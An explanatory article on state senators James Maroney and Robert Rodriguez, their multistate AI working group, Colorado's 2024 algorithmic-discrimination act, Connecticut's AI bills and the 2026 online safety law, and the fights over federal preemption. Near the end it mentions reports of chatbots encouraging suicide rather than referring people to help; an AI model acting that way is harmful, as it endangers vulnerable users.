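# James Maroney and Robert Rodriguez: Leaders of Coordinated State AI Legislation

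## Who are Maroney and Rodriguez, and how did they come to write similar bills?

James Maroney of Connecticut and Robert Rodriguez of Colorado are Democratic state senators who led an attempt by lawmakers in many US states to pass similar laws on artificial intelligence. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI or data privacy, so state legislatures have written their own, and a company that operates nationally may have to follow many of them. In 2024 Maroney and Rodriguez sponsored bills of largely the same design, aimed at discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Only Colorado's bill passed, and in 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law.

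Maroney represents Milford, Orange, West Haven and Woodbridge and is a deputy majority leader, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *James Maroney* page. His influence on technology policy comes mainly from co-chairing the General Law Committee, which handles much of the state's AI legislation. He helped design the Connecticut Data Privacy Act of 2022, which gave residents rights over their personal data and set standards for the companies that hold it. Connecticut was the fifth state with a comprehensive privacy law, according to Bracy's *US state AI legislation in 2025*.

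Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and former insurance analyst, won his seat in 2018 and sponsored Colorado's 2021 privacy law, the third such law in the country. In September 2023 his fellow Senate Democrats elected him majority leader. The majority leader ranks second in the chamber, manages the daily calendar and decides who sits on committees, The Colorado Sun reported at the time.

### From privacy bills to a working group

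Rodriguez said on a law-firm podcast, Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), that Maroney first contacted him after the Colorado privacy bill passed. Maroney had been trying for a couple of years to pass one in Connecticut and asked, in Rodriguez's retelling, "How do we get it done?" The two compared definitions and pitfalls, Connecticut passed its law a year later, and legislators from other states joined the conversation. Maroney placed their first chats slightly earlier, while both were still working on their bills, according to a conference report by IAPP (2023), the association of privacy professionals. He said that legislators tend to get stuck in their state's silo, and that he had wanted to check what he was hearing against what colleagues elsewhere knew.

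Privacy legislation also gave them a reason to start sooner on AI. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared on the podcast with Rodriguez, recalled that early state privacy bills had started from different models. Oklahoma lawmakers wanted companies to get consent before using data, while Virginia and Colorado worked from a Washington State draft and still ended up with different laws. Stauss thought it was almost a miracle that the laws ended up compatible at all. The AI group aimed to agree on basic terms before the bills multiplied.

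Sources date the group's start to 2022 or 2023, depending on whether they count the informal talks that came before its formal meetings. Rodriguez and *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter that both men signed in 2024, date the first talks about AI to 2022, among legislators who mostly knew one another from privacy work. In May 2023, Maroney announced his plan to convene a formal group, and more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank with corporate and foundation funding, served as convener.

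In late 2023 Maroney counted about 100 lawmakers and staff from almost 30 states in the group. By October 2024, when the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) publicly launched it as the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, it had more than 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. In January 2026, however, Rodriguez put the number at about 30 legislators. He did not explain whether he was counting only regular participants or whether the group had shrunk.

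Any state legislator or state official could join the working group, as could their staff. A bipartisan steering committee, chaired by Maroney, chose the topics and speakers. Its eleven members in 2024 included Rodriguez, three Republicans (from Alaska, Florida and Texas) and one non-legislator, an official from California's privacy agency. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page, meetings alternated between open sessions, where outside experts spoke and joined discussions, and closed sessions for lawmakers and staff only. Participants could not disclose who had said what.

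The working group could not bind anyone. Its members could publish model bills, but the other members, the steering committee and FPF did not have to support them. Officially the group did not aim to advance any particular policy, but some members wanted more than an exchange of views. Maryland senator Katie Fry Hester, a steering committee member, told Pluribus News in 2024 that she wanted states to "adopt the same standards simultaneously". To her, success meant similar laws in California, Maryland, New York and Texas. The two positions are compatible, since legislators who share definitions can write similar bills without a group vote, but together they help explain why outsiders took the forum for a drafting committee.

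FPF stopped coordinating the group in February 2025, after opponents of state AI laws attacked its role. Rodriguez said in January 2026 that Princeton now moderated the meetings, which took place every two weeks with help from students and professors. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy runs a similar body, the State AI Policy Forum. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) announced that its first session would be held on September 26, 2025, by invitation only and with a steering committee of state legislators. Kshirsagar presented the Forum as new and did not mention the older group, and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* also described it as a new multistate group. The Forum probably took over the working group's function and at least some of its people, without any formal succession.

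The private chat on the messaging app Signal that Axios revealed in March 2026 is separate from both bodies. New York Assembly member Alex Bores founded the chat, "Frontier AI Legislators", in 2025, and all nine members were Democrats. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* lists the seven states they represented. Connecticut is not on the list, so Maroney was not a member at that time. Colorado is on the list, but Axios did not name its member, so it is unknown whether Rodriguez belonged.

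### The design of the 2024 bills

Maroney's bill came first. He prepared Senate Bill 2 (SB 2) with help from the working group, as Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that February. The bill also covered political deepfakes and revenge pornography. Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205) in Colorado on April 10. Pluribus News later described the Connecticut bill as the model for Colorado's law. *U.S. State AI Legislation*, a study for FPF by Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), found that the term "substantial factor", on which the law's scope depends, first appeared in SB 2 and was later used in the Colorado act. *Colorado is first in nation to pass legislation*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News, counted seven largely similar state bills that year, of which only Colorado's became law.

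Rodriguez said the drafters took some definitions from the European Union's AI Act. The definition of an AI system in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) closely follows that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body whose wording lawmakers in many countries use.

The act's main duties applied only to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. The definition of high-risk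 systems excluded those for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters, unless someone used them to make a consequential decision or as a substantial factor in one.

Legislators argued more over this threshold than over any other part of the definition, according to Rice and colleagues. Industry representatives thought a lower threshold, covering any system that "facilitates" a decision, would have included ordinary office software. Civil rights groups objected to a higher one, which required AI to be the "controlling factor", because a company could escape the law by having an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. The compromise was "substantial factor", which neither side liked.

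The act addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. It did not count a company's own testing for bias as discrimination, or the use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

SB 24-205 divided responsibility between developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, which use high-risk ones. Both had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that had taken such care would not have been in breach merely because its system produced a biased result. A company that carried out the act's specific duties also gained a rebuttable presumption, meaning that in a case brought by the attorney general, the court would assume the company had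 used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

For a developer, those specific duties were mostly about information. It had to give deployers:

- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses
- a summary of the types of data used in training, and the system's known limitations
- an account of how the developer had tested for discrimination and tried to reduce it
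- whatever else a deployer needed to complete an impact assessment.

The developer also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that a system had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every known deployer.

Deployers had more to do. Each needed a risk management program, which would be measured against recognized standards such as the framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each also had to complete an impact assessment for every high-risk system, covering its purpose, discrimination risks, input and output data, and safeguards after launch, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Stauss pointed out that privacy lawyers already knew this kind of work because the Colorado Privacy Act required similar assessments. As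 under that law, companies would keep the documents and give them to the attorney general on request. The drafters had considered making companies file every assessment with the state but dropped the idea because of the cost of storing and reading them.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. The Associated Press reported that AI companies had pushed to ban private lawsuits and had generally succeeded. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, but a company had a defense if it found and fixed the problem through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. Rodriguez described the result as basically a disclosure and transparency bill that asked companies "to try", and as a "chassis" on which legislators could later build rules for particular industries.

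### What a rejected job applicant would have received

Hiring was one of the most common uses of AI that the bills were meant to cover. The Associated Press cited a federal estimate that as many as 83% of employers use algorithms to help with hiring. It also described an experimental Amazon tool that had learned from résumés mostly from men and marked down those containing the word "women's".

Suppose a retailer in Denver with 400 employees buys a screening tool that scores résumés from 0 to 100, and its recruiters read only those that score above 70. A Colorado resident scores 58 and is rejected. The software company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. Because the score can change the outcome of an employment decision, the tool is high-risk even if a recruiter formally signs off on every rejection.

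Before deciding, the retailer would have had to tell the applicant that it was using such a system, explain in plain language what the tool was, what it was for and what kind of decision was at stake, and give its contact details. Once it had turned her down, the Colorado General Assembly's text required the retailer to give her the principal reasons for the decision, including how and how much the score had contributed, what type of data the tool had processed and where the data came from. She could also correct errors, such as an employment gap the tool had wrongly recorded after misreading two dates, and appeal the decision, with a human reviewer if that was technically feasible.

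The act set no deadline for deciding the appeal and gave her no right to the job. The retailer could also withhold trade secrets, but it would have had to tell her it was withholding them and on what basis.

The software company had far fewer direct duties to her. It had to take reasonable care that its tool did not discriminate against people like her, and it had to post its public summary. But its detailed documentation went to the retailer, and it did not have to contact her. If the application had included an interview with a chatbot, a separate rule would have required telling her that it was an AI system, unless this was obvious.

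If she had suspected that the tool marked down older applicants, she could not have sued under SB 24-205. She could have complained to the attorney general, who could have demanded the retailer's impact assessment and records, but the act exempted those documents from Colorado's open records law. She would have kept her rights under existing discrimination law. If she had sued under that law, the retailer could not have relied on the act's presumption of reasonable care, which applied only in cases brought by the attorney general.

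A business with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it did not train the tool on its own data, used it as the developer intended and passed on any comparable assessment from the developer. It would still have owed her the notice, the reasons, the correction and the appeal.

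## Why do they say states should act, and how do they answer critics?

Maroney and Rodriguez made their fullest joint case for state action in the open letter that IAPP published on December 12, 2024, signed by 62 legislators from 32 states. The signers agreed that state AI policy should rest on strong consumer privacy laws, that people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about their lives, and that humans must be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure. They did not endorse a particular bill and accepted that laws might differ from state to state.

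### The case for state action

The signers argued that Congress would probably not act and that states already were acting. In 2023, 18 states and Puerto Rico adopted AI laws or resolutions, and in 2024, 31 states did. The count is generous, since it includes resolutions, study groups and grant programs. Maroney had made the same argument on April 18, 2024, at a news conference with legislators from Colorado, Texas, Alaska, Georgia and Virginia. He called his bill an important first step for the country and said that even if it failed that year, "we worked together as states", according to Insurance Journal (2024). Rodriguez has put more emphasis on how fast AI has grown. In 2026 he said that within a few years it had gone from a nascent industry to something that touched every part of life, and that "our laws must keep up", according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation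 to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

The two men also argued for alignment, because quick action by many legislatures could produce many different laws. In February 2024, Bloomberg Law described Maroney's group as devoted to avoiding a patchwork of laws that technology companies considered too burdensome. If two states define a consequential decision the same way, an employer with staff in both can write one impact assessment instead of two. In May 2024, a week after Colorado's governor signed his bill, Rodriguez said other states could use it as a "starting point", according to Pluribus News' *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026*.

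Both men also signed on to a warning about social media. It had spread through society, the open letter's signers wrote, yet the last major federal privacy law dated from 1998 and covered only children. Maroney returned to the point in December 2025, saying that states had been "the only ones to act" against the harms of social media. The comparison supports acting early more than it supports acting state by state, since the signers were complaining about the lack of a national law.

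The remaining argument is that people will not adopt a technology they distrust. "Everyone wants to feel safe," Maroney said at the April 2024 news conference. The open letter's signers cited a Pew survey in which 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The survey shows that people are worried, but not that laws like these would reassure them. Businesses may also react differently from consumers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, reported in *U S Chamber Letter to Speaker Ritter on SB 2* (2024) that many small companies were already avoiding AI because of "concerns about legal or compliance issues".

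### The patchwork objection

Trade groups mostly agreed that AI needed rules but wanted Congress to write them. On April 22, 2024, two days before the Connecticut Senate debated SB 2, the Consumer Technology Association (2024) opposed the bill. Its chief executive, Gary Shapiro, said that the bill would impose duties "far beyond Connecticut's borders" and could lead to "a patchwork of compliance requirements" that stifled innovation. The association also objected to ambiguous standards and the risk of exposing confidential business information, and said that states with similarly broad laws would score lower in its 2025 ranking of state innovation. Eight days later, the Chamber wrote to the speaker of the Connecticut House, arguing that existing laws already covered many uses of AI and that small businesses feared the cost of complying with many state laws at once. In April 2026, the Consumer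 Technology Association (2026) was still asking Maroney to align his newest bill with "emerging national standards".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a somewhat different objection in his congressional testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. Defenders of state action often call the states laboratories, because one state can try a policy without committing the rest. Thierer replied that this fails when one or two large states in effect set the rules for every national company. Coordination could reduce conflicts between state laws, but it doesn't answer his objection, because if twenty states passed the same bill, state legislators rather than Congress would still have chosen the standard that companies follow.

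Maroney's main answer to the trade groups was the working group. In a December 2024 news article that the Connecticut Hospital Association (2024) circulated, he also said that many critics feared things that were not in the bill but that they thought it left open. He promised "more specificity" in his next version.

Both men gave a more direct reply in 2025, in a joint letter with six other state legislators and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* by Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, called the patchwork argument "a false choice". It argued that nobody was offering a coherent federal law, so the alternative to state laws was almost no lasting law at all. This is a good reason not to block the states while Congress does nothing, but it does not show that complying with many state laws is cheap.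 The letter criticized opponents for not estimating the cost of regulation, but called that cost "relatively modest" without estimating it either.

### What happened to the sister bills

The bills that followed Colorado's are a test of the claim that coordination prevents a patchwork. In February 2025 the AI policy writer Dean Ball, a critic of the bills, listed ten other states with similar measures pending or planned. In Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, he found the same mechanisms throughout and often identical wording, but complained that the bills "vary considerably between states". Only some exempted small businesses, and New Mexico's would have let individuals sue.

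Virginia's bill came closest to joining Colorado's as law. The state Senate passed it 21 to 19, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. The bill used Colorado's terms but differed slightly in scope. According to *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, it listed four grounds on which a system would not count as high-risk, while Colorado's act listed two. One of the extra grounds covered software that performed only a "preparatory task" for a decision. In Colorado, a company with such software would have had to determine whether its output could change the outcome. So even if Youngkin had signed the bill, a company operating in both states would have had to check the same tool separately under each law.

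Similar bills failed in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico, according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*, and by May 2025 Maroney had removed the algorithmic discrimination language from his own.

Texas took a different approach. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the steering committee, had introduced a bill that was in some respects stronger than Colorado's. It would have created a state AI council with power to issue binding rules, as Ball noted in Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead*. The working group's members had never expected Texas to copy the other states exactly. In December 2024 Maroney told Pluribus News that the group would take public comments on its own model bill and on Capriglione's, which the outlet thought could become a model for Republican states. Capriglione rewrote his bill after business groups and free-market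 advocates objected. Governor Greg Abbott signed the new version on June 22, 2025, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) called it "more accommodating of technology and innovation". Many of its duties apply to state agencies, which must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and may not use AI for harmful "social scoring", as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* explained. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, before any of Colorado's rules.

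The working group's members agreed on shared definitions, but their states did not end up with the same laws, because each bill had to get through a different legislature and past a different governor. No one can say how much more the bills would have differed without the group. The claim that aligned laws would make compliance easier also remains untested, because no two states ever had such laws in force.

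### Relying on companies to report themselves

Labor and consumer groups thought the bills were too weak. Companies would assess their own systems and report any discrimination they found, but no government body or independent organization would test the systems (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024, *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes*). Kjersten Forseth represented the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions that opposed Colorado's bill. She said it was already hard to deal with companies worth billions and that the bill gave them "an extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer".

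Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, explained that an outsider conducts an audit, while a company can write its own impact assessment, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. Other critics doubted that attorneys general had the staff or expertise to check every workplace.

The unions' position softened once the bill had passed. Forseth spoke for its importance in a House co-sponsor's press release, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law*. The Colorado AFL-CIO and a Teamsters local then joined civil rights and consumer groups in a letter that the Consumer Federation of America (2024) published. They called the law "a welcome step" and wanted to keep its notices, explanations and appeals. But they asked legislators to:

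- ban the sale and use of discriminatory AI decision systems outright
- make companies test whether their tools actually measured what they were supposed to measure
- remove the presumptions and defenses that let companies "escape accountability"
- let consumers and local district attorneys go to court.

The lawmakers replied that the bills were a beginning. Alaska senator Shelley Hughes, a Republican, said at the April 2024 news conference that a law was "not in stone". Rodriguez told the same audience, "Every bill we run is going to end the world as we know it", and said his bill attempted something no state had done to that extent. In May he promised "to get this right". None of this answers the objection, because a company that did not look hard for discrimination would still have had little to report.

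Industry, by contrast, objected to both assessments and lawsuits. Bedayn and colleagues reported that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a similar bill because impact assessments might become public in litigation. Workday, which sells personnel software, endorsed that bill only after its sponsors dropped the right to sue, arguing that lawsuits would leave decisions to judges with little technical knowledge. Maroney and Rodriguez would therefore probably have lost some business support if they had required outside audits or allowed private lawsuits. This explains their compromise, though it does not make self-reporting more reliable.

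### Who wrote the bills?

The charge that industry had written the bills also centered on Workday. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a confidential draft of the company's model bill with bills in six states. Key language in Maroney's bill matched the draft "nearly verbatim". Maroney told the outlet that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the draft. Workday confirmed that one of those executives had presented the company's views to his working group on March 1.

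The critics objected mainly to the "controlling factor" threshold in Workday's draft. They said that without independent audits, no employer would admit that software was in control, and Scherer called the threshold "a loophole that swallows the entire law". The concern was more pointed because Derek Mobley, a Black job applicant over 40, was suing Workday over more than 100 rejections that he blamed on its hiring software. Workday said the suit had no merit.

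At the news conference in April, Maroney said articles had accused him and Capriglione of peddling "industry-written bills" even though the industry was spending heavily to defeat the bills. He pointed to the Consumer Technology Association, which had bought advertisements and built a website against his bill. He said he had worked with people "from industry, from academia, from civil society".

The rebuttal shows that the industry was divided, but Workday could still have influenced the bill. A company can help write a bill that its trade association opposes, and Maroney had already acknowledged receiving the draft. The later compromise on "substantial factor" is better evidence in his favor, because it closed the loophole that had worried critics most. But the final Colorado act still matched what Workday had wanted on impact assessments and private lawsuits.

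### The charge of importing European law

By early 2025 the bills' opponents had begun to suspect a different author. Ball argued that the Future of Privacy Forum existed in large part "to facilitate the export of European technology regulation to American state legislatures". He noted that nearly every legislator on the working group's steering committee had introduced an algorithmic discrimination bill, and that Virginia's four exemptions were almost the same as those in the European Union's AI Act. But he conceded that nobody could say who had "led" the drafting.

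FPF answered on February 25, 2025, in a statement by its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). He wrote that FPF "does not work to import European-style regulation into US states". He said that lawmakers had set the working group's agenda, that over 90% of FPF's money came from the private sector, and that no government grant had paid for its work with the group. He also said that FPF had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with a conservative think tank. FPF withdrew from the working group in the same statement, because misperceptions about the group might harm its wider mission.

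On April 7, after the withdrawal, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation. In his letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he objected that FPF had refused to name the group's members beyond its steering committee, and noted that it had retitled a 2024 press release about its federal grants and removed references to equity and to President Biden's executive order on AI. Cruz asked for the names of everyone at FPF who had worked with the group, a list of its meetings and participants, and all documents about the grants. In an accompanying release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, the committee called FPF a "woke AI nonprofit" and "a key player" in creating the Texas bill, a role FPF had already denied.

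Cruz raised fair questions about FPF's openness, but he did not show that grants had paid for the working group or that FPF had written any state's bill. Still, FPF was closer to the working group's chairman, Maroney, than the phrase "neutral facilitator" suggests. He sat on the first leadership council of FPF's Center for Artificial Intelligence, according to Lawfare's profile of him.

The charge that the bills were European in content is partly right. CSIS found that Virginia's drafters had copied the AI Act's exemptions and its rules for labeling AI-generated content, and that their concept of a "consequential decision" largely mirrored one in Europe's data protection law. Colorado's drafters had also borrowed from the AI Act. But the bills' obligations were much lighter. Virginia's bill was about 6,000 words, compared with almost 90,000 for the AI Act. The AI Act treats each AI system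 as a product that must meet technical requirements, and it lets national authorities take a system off the market. Virginia's bill regulated only the companies and left enforcement to the attorney general. Ball based his cost estimate, up to 17% of a company's AI spending, on a study of the AI Act, so it is probably too high for the state bills. His point about liability was stronger, since the state bills would have made companies liable for negligence and the EU had just dropped its own plan for AI liability.

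### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a provision to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Members of the working group began organizing against it, and Maryland's Katie Fry Hester contacted Republicans who had signed the 2024 open letter, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*. Maroney blamed venture capital investors, whose views he told Pluribus News were "permeating the Trump administration" and reaching the states. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported a moratorium. His office told the Reason Foundation for *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* that states should hold off for several years so that Congress could write "a true 50-state solution".

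In their joint letter, Maroney, Rodriguez and their co-authors objected that the provision would block existing state laws and put nothing in their place. They also rejected the argument that regulation would make the United States lose the race with China. Chinese and American companies were building similar models by similar methods, they wrote, and China had caught up despite having more national AI rules. Their constitutional argument was weaker. They thought the provision probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. But Congress may override state law when it regulates interstate commerce, and they expected the provision's defenders to say so.

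The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium after attempts to shorten it to five years failed, according to the Center for American Progress. On July 1, Maroney compared state AI laws to "a neighborhood watch for computer programs" and said working families could not wait a decade for protection (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws*, 2025).

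Congress declined for a second time to include a moratorium when it left one out of that year's defense bill, the law firm Manatt noted in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. Trump named Colorado's law as an example.

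Rodriguez was defiant, telling Colorado Politics (2025) the next day, "It's a feather in my cap, I guess." He predicted lawsuits and questioned whether a president could override state law. He and his House co-sponsor, Brianna Titone, said they would continue their work, Westword reported. In Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney, Looney & Duff Oppose Trump Executive Order to Block State AI* (2025), Maroney again argued that people had to feel safe using AI before the country could benefit fully from it, and he called the order "a major step in the wrong direction".

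### Federal preemption in December 2026

As of December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general. The White House published a legislative framework in March that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 act, but the legislature replaced the act before any court ruled.

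The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules for deployers, who carried most of the duties in the 2024 bills.

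In November Trahan proposed going further in the states' favor with "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law that protects people more than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances of her proposal. Companies would have a national minimum but would still have to follow stricter rules in some states, so the trade groups' objection to a patchwork would remain.

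## What happened to Maroney's bills in Connecticut?

Maroney put forward an AI bill every year from 2023 to 2026. Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, signed the 2023 and 2026 bills. The 2024 and 2025 bills, which resembled Colorado's, passed the Senate but died in the House after Lamont threatened to veto them.

### The 2023 act and the first veto threat

The 2023 bill, SB 1103, started with broader rules but ended up mainly governing state agencies. It required the state government to disclose its own use of AI, according to CT Mirror, a nonprofit news outlet. The House gave it final passage unanimously on May 30. It probably helped that private companies had little to oppose in the final version.

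SB 2 of 2024 would have put duties on those companies. *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that, besides its rules for high-risk systems, the bill covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. It would also have set up an AI advisory council and training for workers. After the Senate passed the bill, Lamont told CT Insider that he would veto it.

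He did not think "you want 50 states each doing their own thing", and he did not want Connecticut to go first. If the federal government would not lead, he said, the governors should act "as a collective". He also worried that a burdensome law would drive away AI start-ups: "They'll be in Georgia or Texas." His economic development department had warned at a public hearing that some of the rules could hinder early-stage businesses. He thought legislators were moving too fast, with only days left to pass a bill they had just spent two weeks rewriting. He preferred a smaller bill against deepfake pornography and deceptive synthetic media before elections.

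Lamont wanted to act collectively with other governors, much as Maroney was already doing with legislators from other states. Colorado's governor signed a similar bill that same month, so Connecticut would not have been the only state with such a law. That would not have eased the worry about losing start-ups to Georgia or Texas, since neither had one. But Lazzaro did not report that any company had threatened to leave.

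The veto threat was enough to stop the bill. House Speaker Matt Ritter, also a Democrat, declined to call it for a vote.

### The second attempt

Maroney tried again in 2025 with another SB 2. At a public hearing early that year that he later called "a little spicy", Dan O'Keefe, Lamont's commissioner of economic and community development, told him, "I think we're too early here." Maroney answered that many people looked back at social media and wished they had "done something then", according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation advocates steer around more potholes* (2025).

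Colorado now had a law, so the administration could no longer object to being first. O'Keefe argued instead that a state with 1% of the US population should not be among the first few, CT Mirror reported. He also thought entrepreneurs would take the bill to mean that "you can't innovate here" because the state did not yet understand the technology. Maroney's comparison with social media was a reasonable answer on timing, but it did not address Connecticut's size. His better answer on size was coordination with other states, because a small state matters more to companies if its rules match those of larger ones. That answer weakened in March, when Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill.

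Maroney had more organized support than the year before. Nine groups, including the Connecticut AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports and the state's NAACP conference, signed a letter supporting the bill but asked him to strengthen it. Instead, late amendments meant to win over Governor Lamont weakened the requirements to produce annual impact assessments and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The remaining bill mostly required companies to disclose their use of AI to consumers. Lamont still threatened a veto, and after the Senate passed the bill, Ritter again declined to call it for a vote.

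Opposition in the legislature came from both parties. Melissa Osborne, a Democratic state representative, joined two Republican senators in speaking against the bill in the Judiciary Committee. One of the senators, John Kissel, also cited the Trump administration's support for AI as a reason to wait.

Some related measures became law that year. The budget included $500,000 for an online AI academy and made it a crime to share deepfake revenge pornography, a change Lamont had wanted in 2024. A separate privacy law, SB 1295, let people opt out of automated decisions on matters such as housing, insurance and health care, and question the results. CT Mirror listed employment among those decisions. But Connecticut's privacy law does not protect people acting in an employment context, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), so job applicants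 cannot use the opt-out.

After the session Maroney said he would try again to pass comprehensive rules, according to Pluribus News' *Q&A*.

### Why Lamont signed in 2026

The bill that succeeded, SB 5, had separate rules for chatbots, hiring, social media and several other subjects, but it lacked the general duties for high-risk AI found in earlier comprehensive bills. The Senate passed it 32 to 4 on April 21, and the House passed it 131 to 17 on May 1.

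Published accounts differ on when the bill became law. The official record, the Connecticut General Assembly's *List of Bills Passed as of June 6* (2026), gives May 27. Holland & Knight gave May 29, as did the law firm Wiley in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). Lamont announced the signing and held a ceremony in Hartford on June 2.

At the ceremony, Lamont said he had changed his position because he realized that neither the federal government nor the social media companies were doing much, according to WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media*. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is time for the states to take action." This cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress had not passed a general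 AI law in 2024 or 2025 either, and he threatened a veto both times.

The bill had changed more than Congress had. It required no risk assessments or internal governance programs, and it did not mention "algorithmic discrimination", as Holland & Knight noted. Lamont's office had helped write it with Maroney and Attorney General William Tong. Lamont could present parts of it as good for business, such as AI training and a plan for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under lighter rules. But most of his statement was about children and social media, which had not been the main subject of the earlier bills.

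Like Maroney, leading Democrats in several states scaled back their AI bills after two years of ambitious attempts, according to Pluribus News' *Dems pivot on AI regulation as pushback heats up*. The outlet attributed this to hostility from President Trump and his allies in technology and venture capital, and to caution among industry-friendly Democratic governors. The second reason clearly fits Connecticut, but it is harder to tell how much the first influenced Maroney, since he publicly opposed Trump's order against state AI laws.

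Two other explanations are plausible but rest on inference. One is that Connecticut no longer had to go first, at least on chatbots. Holland & Knight listed eight other states with laws on AI that can sustain a relationship with its users, among them California, New York and Georgia, where Lamont had feared the start-ups would go. The other is that Lamont was seeking a third term. He won the Democratic primary in August with 68% of the vote, according to *Connecticut 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026) from CBIA, the state's business association. Protecting children online is an attractive cause for a candidate, but neither he nor Maroney mentioned the campaign in their statements.

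### What the 2026 law requires

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is 74 pages long and takes effect in stages. Several parts came into force on October 1, 2026, along with new privacy rules (Lockhart, *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

| Part of the law | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers | October 1, 2026; the largest developers need an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027 |
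| Employers cannot use AI as a defense against a discrimination complaint | October 1, 2026 |
| Rules for AI companions | January 1, 2027 |
| Notices about AI in employment decisions | October 1, 2027 |
| Regulatory sandbox | Officials start on a plan on July 1, 2027, and send recommendations by January 1, 2028 |
| Social media rules for minors | January 1, 2028 |

**Chatbots.** The rules cover "AI companions", meaning chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. They do not cover ordinary customer service bots, chatbots that only discuss a video game, or simple voice assistants. Maroney said there had been reports of chatbots encouraging suicide when they should have referred people to help.

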